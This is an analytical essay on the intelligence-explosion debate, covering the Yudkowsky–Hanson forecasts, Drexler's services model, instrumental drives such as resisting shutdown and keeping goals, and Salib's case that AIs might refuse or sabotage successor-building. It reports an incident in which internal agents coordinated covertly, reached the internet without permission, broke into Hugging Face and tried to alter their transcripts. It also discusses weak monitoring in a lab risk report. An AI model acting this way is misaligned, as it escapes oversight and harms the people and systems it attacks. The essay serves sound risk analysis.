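| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI |
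| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | No, models learn from text instead |
| Will AI projects share improvements easily? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Accumulated knowledge and hardware | Both algorithms and compute, on a huge scale |
| Will AI systems be general or specialised? | General | Specialised, as Yudkowsky summarised his view | The leading models are general |

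Hanson was right about sharing, the issue that bears most directly on whether one project can pull ahead. Most developers now use some form of the transformer, so a better transformer can help with speech, images and language. Developers can even average the weights of two image generators that share a design and training data, and get a working mixture of both.

Yudkowsky also underestimated the hardware a mind would need. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, which starts with a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". Anthropic, by contrast, now spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing.

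Hanson, too, was seriously wrong when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, since today's models came from something close to that. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people know, and models do inherit it from text people wrote.

The last row also supports Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI able to do biology research as people do it would need a whole mind behind that ability, and could therefore learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only one such job to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and break into computers.

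Yudkowsky also listed outcomes that would count against his view. He thought it unlikely that researchers would use huge amounts of hardware to bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. That is roughly what happened until about 2025. He ruled out the AI then passing the most intelligent humans, still without understanding its own workings, and continuing to improve smoothly. Current systems are beginning to test this prediction. They are superhuman at some tasks and cannot interpret their own weights, and progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without runaway acceleration.

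In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a system that feeds its improvements back into itself should either stall or explode. He thought anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

The keyhole looks wider than Yudkowsky thought. In the calculation that tested Naam's estimate, a feedback loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually makes algorithmic progress 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Values of *s* from 0.33 to 0.9 give a lasting speed-up of between 1.5 and 10 times, so more than half of the range below 1 leads to neither a stall nor runaway growth. Yudkowsky could reply that *s* will rise as AI takes over more of the research, and that a system might pass through this range quickly. That is possible, but the keyhole argument provides no evidence about how *s* changes.

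### Whether the leader pulls away

*Foom Update* (Hanson, 2022) gives two further signs against a local explosion. The newest AI systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, and the best was not much better than the second or third best. The first observation is out of date, but the second still counts somewhat against a local explosion, because no single project has a monopoly on automated research. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and Anthropic and OpenAI report much the same.

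A close race between AI developers may not stay close. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If software quality grows exponentially, a fixed lead in time keeps the leader's software better by the same ratio. For example, if quality doubles every 4.5 months, a developer with a three-month lead always has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises. If two developers are three months apart on the accelerating curve that Chan and colleagues calculated, the leader's software is about ten times as good by month 17.

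This calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In the debate, Hanson listed leaks of information and shared standards among the factors that narrow the best competitor's lead. Staff change jobs, researchers publish papers, and rivals study each other's products. But a company can reduce leaks by keeping its best systems for its own use, much like UberTool, and most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected this to happen. Whether one project pulls away depends on whether rivals can copy improvements faster than the leader makes them, and nobody has measured this for a company whose research is fully automated.

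Even if Hanson is right about sharing, people might not benefit from it. Yudkowsky considered an explosion in which many AI systems traded discoveries freely. No one could install those discoveries in a human brain, so humans would be like a country that cannot adopt any new technology. Hanson thought property rights and other institutions could still protect people's interests. This disagreement does not depend on how many projects take part.

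### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the need for a single mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. People develop AI by dividing the work into tasks, and Drexler argued that different AI services could take over those tasks. One might propose changes to a training method, another write the code, another run experiments within a fixed budget, and another check the results. Each service would deliver a result and stop, and none would need a lasting goal.

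As the services improved, research would speed up and produce better services. The technology as a whole would improve recursively, although no system redesigned itself. Drexler thought the full set of services could be as general as any single agent, because it would include services for developing new ones. He accepted that people might build superintelligent agents, but he saw them as a possible product of automated research rather than what would drive it. AlphaEvolve, which has slightly shortened the training of Google's models, is close to what he described.

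One objection, which Gwern Branwen made in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), is that buyers want agents. A customer who has to approve every step loses time, while a system that acts for itself can work continuously. It can also choose what information to gather and what calculations to run, which should help it learn faster. The market has largely moved toward agents, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to require less of it.

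Drexler's description still fits part of what happens in AI laboratories. Most agents receive a limited task and stop when it is done, and people choose the larger goals. He did not foresee how much of the work general-purpose models would do. The services that write and check the code may be two copies of the same model with different instructions.

This strengthens another objection, that a combination of services may act as a single agent. A set of services that picks its own experiments to raise a test score is already pursuing an outcome, even if no single service has that goal. Drexler replied that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by making them different from one another, giving them separate tasks and limiting their communication.

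The Hugging Face incident shows that giving agents separate tasks may not be enough to prevent them from coordinating. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents all came from one developer, so they were probably less varied than Drexler's argument requires. But copying one good model is much cheaper than developing a thousand different ones, and companies have little commercial reason to provide the variety he wanted.

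### Societies of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who work in a Google research team, go further than Drexler and argue that intelligence was never a property of single minds. They describe earlier "intelligence explosions" as the formation of new social units rather than upgrades to individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate without each person rediscovering it, and writing and law extended this to institutions that outlive their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economic role of the accounting system, and they consider that system more intelligent than he was.

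They find the same pattern inside current models. In an earlier study, two of them and their co-authors examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. They found something like a debate, in which different perspectives questioned and checked one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and it became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers. Accuracy on hard problems improved when the researchers amplified the debate, which is better evidence that it helps than a correlation would be.

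Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent with a difficult problem could split into several copies, give each a part of the problem and merge the results, and any copy could split again. Intelligence would then grow as a city does. (Hanson used the same comparison to argue that progress would be gradual.)

Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of argument, writing that if dividing thought among separate brains were really more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. This reply is weak because evolution works only in small steps, which could not produce a four-headed ape. Experiments with teams of AI agents are more useful, and they support neither side completely. Teams often beat single agents, but the gains usually shrink as the teams grow.

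The paper's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion. All the voices in a model's internal debate come from one set of weights, which one company controls. A laboratory with millions of such agents would be a society in the sense that Evans and colleagues intend, yet it could still get far ahead of everyone else. Their argument therefore counts against a solitary mind, but not against Yudkowsky's lone project. It also doesn't show that a policy against a "monolithic singularity" would target a technology that may never exist, because a policy that restricts the most advanced project would apply even if that project were a society of agents.

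Their practical proposal is more persuasive. Today's main training methods correct one model at a time, and Evans and colleagues doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They suggest building institutions with fixed roles. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those positions. Similarly, a labour department's AI might have the role of auditing a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. The audit would help only if the auditing system did not share the blind spots or aims of the system it audited.

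### Three loops and who would control them

How widely an explosion is spread also depends on what the AI systems improve. Each of the types in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a feedback loop to the one before:

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What takes the most time | Who would probably control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs | One company or one country |
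| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Developing and introducing new chips | AI developers and a few chip companies in several countries |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories and power plants | Many industries and countries |

Forethought expects the broader types to start more gradually, but thinks they could eventually become very fast, because robots could build the factories that make more chips and robots. These types could also happen even if software progress stalled. Forethought estimates that the three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

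Yudkowsky's lone project is most plausible in a software explosion, because a company with enough chips could run the whole loop inside its own data centres. Hanson's account fits a full-stack explosion much better, because no AI developer can make advanced chips without suppliers in several countries, and each supplier could demand a share of the gains or refuse to cooperate.

If a software explosion came first, the company that controlled it might soon also have the best chip designers and robot engineers, and could use them to dominate the slower loops. But if software soon reached a ceiling, the company's rivals would have years to catch up while everyone waited for new factories. Who controls a full-stack explosion may therefore depend on how much software can improve before further progress requires better hardware.

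### Whether superintelligence comes first

In Good's version, people build an ultraintelligent machine and an explosion follows. In most recent accounts, the explosion begins first and produces superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, trace the acceleration to AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* likewise starts with automated AI research and ends with superintelligence, perhaps as "a small civilization of billions" of systems. For Chan and colleagues, a very large workforce of expert-level AI researchers drives the explosion and produces superhuman systems.

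Even Yudkowsky did not think an intelligence explosion had to start with a superintelligence. He expected strong self-improvement to begin by the time an AI was slightly more capable than humans and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. Chalmers also allowed his series to begin with a system that had little general intelligence but was good at improving itself.

The limited evidence from 2026 favours this order. AI already appears to account for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, although none of the company's AI research was fully autonomous in August. A substantial acceleration therefore does not require a superintelligent agent, but an explosion still might. If choosing research directions turns out to be the last bottleneck, progress might stay only a few times faster until some system chooses them better than the best human researchers. That system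 would come before the explosion and could fairly be called its cause. But it would need to be superhuman only at AI research, and its developer would almost certainly run many copies of it.

The answer also depends on what counts as a superintelligence. Twenty million AI researchers of expert ability might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense as soon as they started work, in which case superintelligence would come before the explosion, as Good described. If the term means only a single agent that far surpasses every human at nearly everything, such an agent is more likely to be a product of the explosion than its cause. A government that waited for such an agent before preparing would probably miss the period when preparation is easiest.

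## What the agent would want, and how that could end in catastrophe

An intelligence explosion would produce systems that are very good at achieving results, so its consequences would depend heavily on which results they pursue. Writers on AI risk usually say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about. This definition doesn't require feelings, so Searle's claim that machines have no motives doesn't settle what a superintelligent machine would do.

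### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't assume that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be wiser and so would not want to harm anyone. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where an agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. A superintelligence could devote itself to calculating digits of pi, or to counting the grains of sand on an island.

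Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates the idea with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man dislikes pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

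The most serious objection is that there may be objective moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover them and act on them just because it understands them. David Hume would have denied that understanding is enough, because he thought beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly without ever coming to understand morality. To refute the thesis, an opponent would have to show that nobody can be extremely good at planning without also being morally good, which is hard to believe when some capable people have terrible aims. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), similarly argues that some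 people become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined might not.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom expected a simple goal, such as calculating pi, to be easier to give a machine than human values. Current models learn a lot about human values from text, which he did not foresee. But a system can know what people value without pursuing it, and Pachocki's essay describes OpenAI's systems as less reliable in new situations at applying the values they were taught.

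### Why different goals lead to similar plans

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, some of its behaviour may be predictable. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that some steps help with so many goals that most advanced AI systems would take them. He calls these steps drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom calls the same pattern instrumental convergence, because "drive" suggests an inner urge. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which almost everyone has good reason to do but nobody has a drive to do.

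In a 2008 conference talk, posted online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to improve itself, because a faster search algorithm takes effort once and then helps in every later game. If it spends a week rewriting its software and can then play 10% more games a week, it makes up for the lost week after ten weeks and gains from then on. A robot that expected its owner to scrap it in two months would do better to keep playing. The incentive therefore depends on its goal extending far enough into the future.

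The robot also has a reason to keep its goal. Suppose it could rewrite its software so that it cared about draughts instead of chess. It would have no regrets afterwards, but it has to decide while it still cares only about chess, and by that standard a future full of draughts is worthless, so it should reject the change. It should also study its software closely before editing it, in case an improvement alters the goal by accident.

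This reasoning assumes that the goal concerns the outside world. If the robot instead wanted a high number in the register that counts its wins, its best plan would be to increase the number directly and stop playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a button and refused food.

Omohundro and Bostrom also describe cases in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. It might adopt a desire to keep its promises and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. A desire for revenge could deter attackers. The agent might delete part of a goal that used a lot of memory and would almost never matter. It might also have a goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate.

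Two further drives, to preserve itself and to acquire resources, would bring an AI into conflict with people more directly. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Most goals are also easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computers, which people may already be using. Bostrom notes that even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent would use. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them and building better instruments for counting, because each check would make success slightly more certain. It would stop only if further checking meant giving up something it cared about.

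Self-improvement is the most important drive for the intelligence explosion, since Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to stop a series of ever better machines. Bostrom doesn't think every agent would want more intelligence, because one with reliable expert advisers might not need it. Similarly, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. But an agent with an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence might gain control over the whole future, so it would have a very strong reason to improve itself.

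### Objections to the drives

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, separates a weak claim that advanced AI systems could have these drives from a strong claim that they very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim also depends on what kinds of agents people build, which nobody could deduce from the mathematics of rational choice.

Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip. Evolution and markets remove such weaknesses only when rivals exploit them, but an AI examining its own design could remove them all in advance. Bostrom is less sure that it would. An agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies loses little by having them, and removing them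 takes effort.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers defined. This is a good reply to the chess example, because Deep Blue searched among chess moves, and no chess move prevents someone from pulling the plug. The objection is weaker when the agent can run code and use the internet, because its possible actions include many that its developers never considered.

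Developers can also try to counteract the drives, as Omohundro's definition allows. They can give an agent short tasks, reward it for accepting correction and train it to stop when asked. Omohundro doubted that forbidding self-modification would work, because a capable agent would treat the ban as an obstacle to its goal. Training the agent to accept correction is more promising if it changes the agent's goals, but developers then have to find out whether it did.

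### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

Humans fear that a more capable AI would pursue its own goals at their expense. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor. If the AI could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, it might do better not to build one.

Salib explains why an AI may find it hard to copy its goal into a successor. Suppose developers trained an AI by rewarding it for every paperclip it made. If the AI trains its successor with the same rule, the successor earns a reward only for paperclips that the successor makes, and the two compete for steel. Rewarding the successor for paperclips made by either AI would remove this conflict, but the two could still end up with different goals. Bending metal always earned a reward in training, so the first AI may have come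 to care about bending metal rather than about paperclips. The successor may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to care about casting. It would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider this a disaster because the successor would not be bending metal.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

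An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but if its goals were selfish, the copies would be rivals. Running the same mind on faster hardware seems safer, though it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory. In the Löbian obstacle, an extreme version of Salib's problem, an agent that demands proof that its successor is safe cannot approve even a harmless one.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning its successors with its own goals.

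| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans, before Salib considers how likely each order is |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk, improves itself, aligns successors | Waits until it can align them | Low |
| Sees the risk, aligns successors, improves itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improves itself, sees the risk, aligns successors | Improves, then stops until it can align them | Moderate |
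| Improves itself, aligns successors, sees the risk | Never stops improving | High |
| Aligns successors before doing either of the others | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely. Most people can follow the argument that a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress will pause when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that if alignment were easier than self-improvement, humans could probably solve it soon, so the last row is less alarming than it looks.

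Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal alone, 100 with an aligned successor and none with a misaligned one. It should refuse to build the successor unless the chance of aligning it is above 10%. If people are about to replace the AI anyway, so that it can achieve only one unit alone, the threshold falls to 1%. Salib's argument therefore works best for an agent that has a lasting goal, cannot align a successor and does not expect anyone to replace it soon.

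AI companies do not meet the last condition. People decide when to build the next model, and AI agents carry out much of the work. Salib acknowledges that humans could make AI superhuman themselves, including by running millions of coordinated human-level systems. In the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a commenter responds to an argument like Salib's by saying that developers will have AI systems do the work whatever the systems prefer, and have already begun.

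Events since 2024 mostly support the commenter. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, although nobody has solved alignment. Present models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten. If so, Salib's argument does not yet apply to them. If later models have such goals, they may not openly refuse to help build a successor. Salib suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research to prevent the creation of a superintelligence, and that this could protect people from the dangers of their own work. But if AI systems could secretly block their developers' work, the developers would already have lost a good deal of control.

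### Three paths from an explosion to disaster

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could greatly increase the risks from advanced AI. Only one of the three requires AI systems to disobey people.

**Society falls behind.** New dangers could arrive faster than people can prepare for them. This would matter less where attack and defence both speed up. In cybersecurity, for example, AI can help find and repair flaws, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs. Biology is more worrying. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Governments would also have less time to agree not to develop a particular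 technology.

**People lose control.** As AI systems take over research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They could use other AI systems to supervise the work, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors so that they shared its aims. Salib describes the same problem of getting successors to share an AI's aims, but here the AI would be using its developer's computers and staff to solve it. More capable systems might also establish themselves outside their operators' computers, as networks that people could not easily shut down. Chan and colleagues think that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction or to a world in which people have little influence.

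**A few people gain too much power.** Companies, courts, governments and armies restrain one another only while none can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade or manipulate important officials. In the longer run, a ruler who had automated the police, the army and the civil service would need far less cooperation from other people. Perfectly obedient AI systems would make this easier, so solving alignment would not prevent it.

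A measure meant to prevent loss of control could also help to concentrate power. Governments might want to be able to slow down automated research, but Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

Chan and colleagues regard all these outcomes as uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and permits. AI systems could also speed up safety research. If the best technology spread quickly, perhaps no single company or country would gain a lasting advantage.

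### Whether intelligence turns into power

A superintelligent agent with dangerous aims would need some way to act on them, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that it would find one. They reason that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and that an AI with an internet connection could earn or steal money, get people to work for it and develop technology that humans don't have. They also argue that we could not expect to foresee its methods, just as Aztec soldiers could not have foreseen guns.

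Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the usual picture of superintelligence because it conflates capability with power. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, and people will have AI among their tools. They also think people can control AI in many ways even without giving it the right values. Developers can limit a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other technologies.

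Their account of human history resembles Jebari and Lundborg's view that most of the growth in human power came from techne, the ability to solve problems using technology. But chimpanzees did not invent that technology, so intelligence was necessary even if it was not enough. We therefore can't tell from this history how much power a more intelligent newcomer could gain, especially one that could use human technology from the start.

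Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence about speed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that most knowledge work now takes place through the internet. That would once have sounded incredible, yet the change took decades and had little effect on productivity. He expects most future work to be specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. The bottleneck in human review at Anthropic supports part of this.

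The same bottleneck points to a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because an AI does not have to seize power if people give it power to save time. Their reassurance also does not cover the system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how humans and AI will divide work does not apply to superintelligent AI, a concept they "view as incoherent as usually conceptualized".

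How quickly ability turns into power may differ from one field to another. A skilled agent can hack into a distant computer within hours. Building factories or winning a government's trust takes much longer, which gives people more time to intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the agent to get from the kind of power it can gain quickly to the kind that takes longer before anyone stops it. They give reasons to think this is possible, but their analogies cannot establish how likely it is.

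### What current systems show

AI agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions in 2026. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known real-world harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the cases involving its own models partly on poor operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fits Omohundro's basic point that an agent with a harmless goal may choose harmful means. It is much weaker evidence that present agents have lasting goals of their own or want to survive or gain power.

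Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment risk with eight claims. Two of these are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being either well aligned or incapable of catastrophic harm.

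Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

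Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An outside team with more access might have found stronger reasons for either reassurance or alarm.

Limited ability is a poor reason for long-term confidence, because an intelligence explosion would remove the limits. The review assessed the models as they were about three months before it was published. If progress were ten times faster than today, those three months would bring as much progress as roughly two and a half years do now, and the company would have long since replaced the systems the review described.
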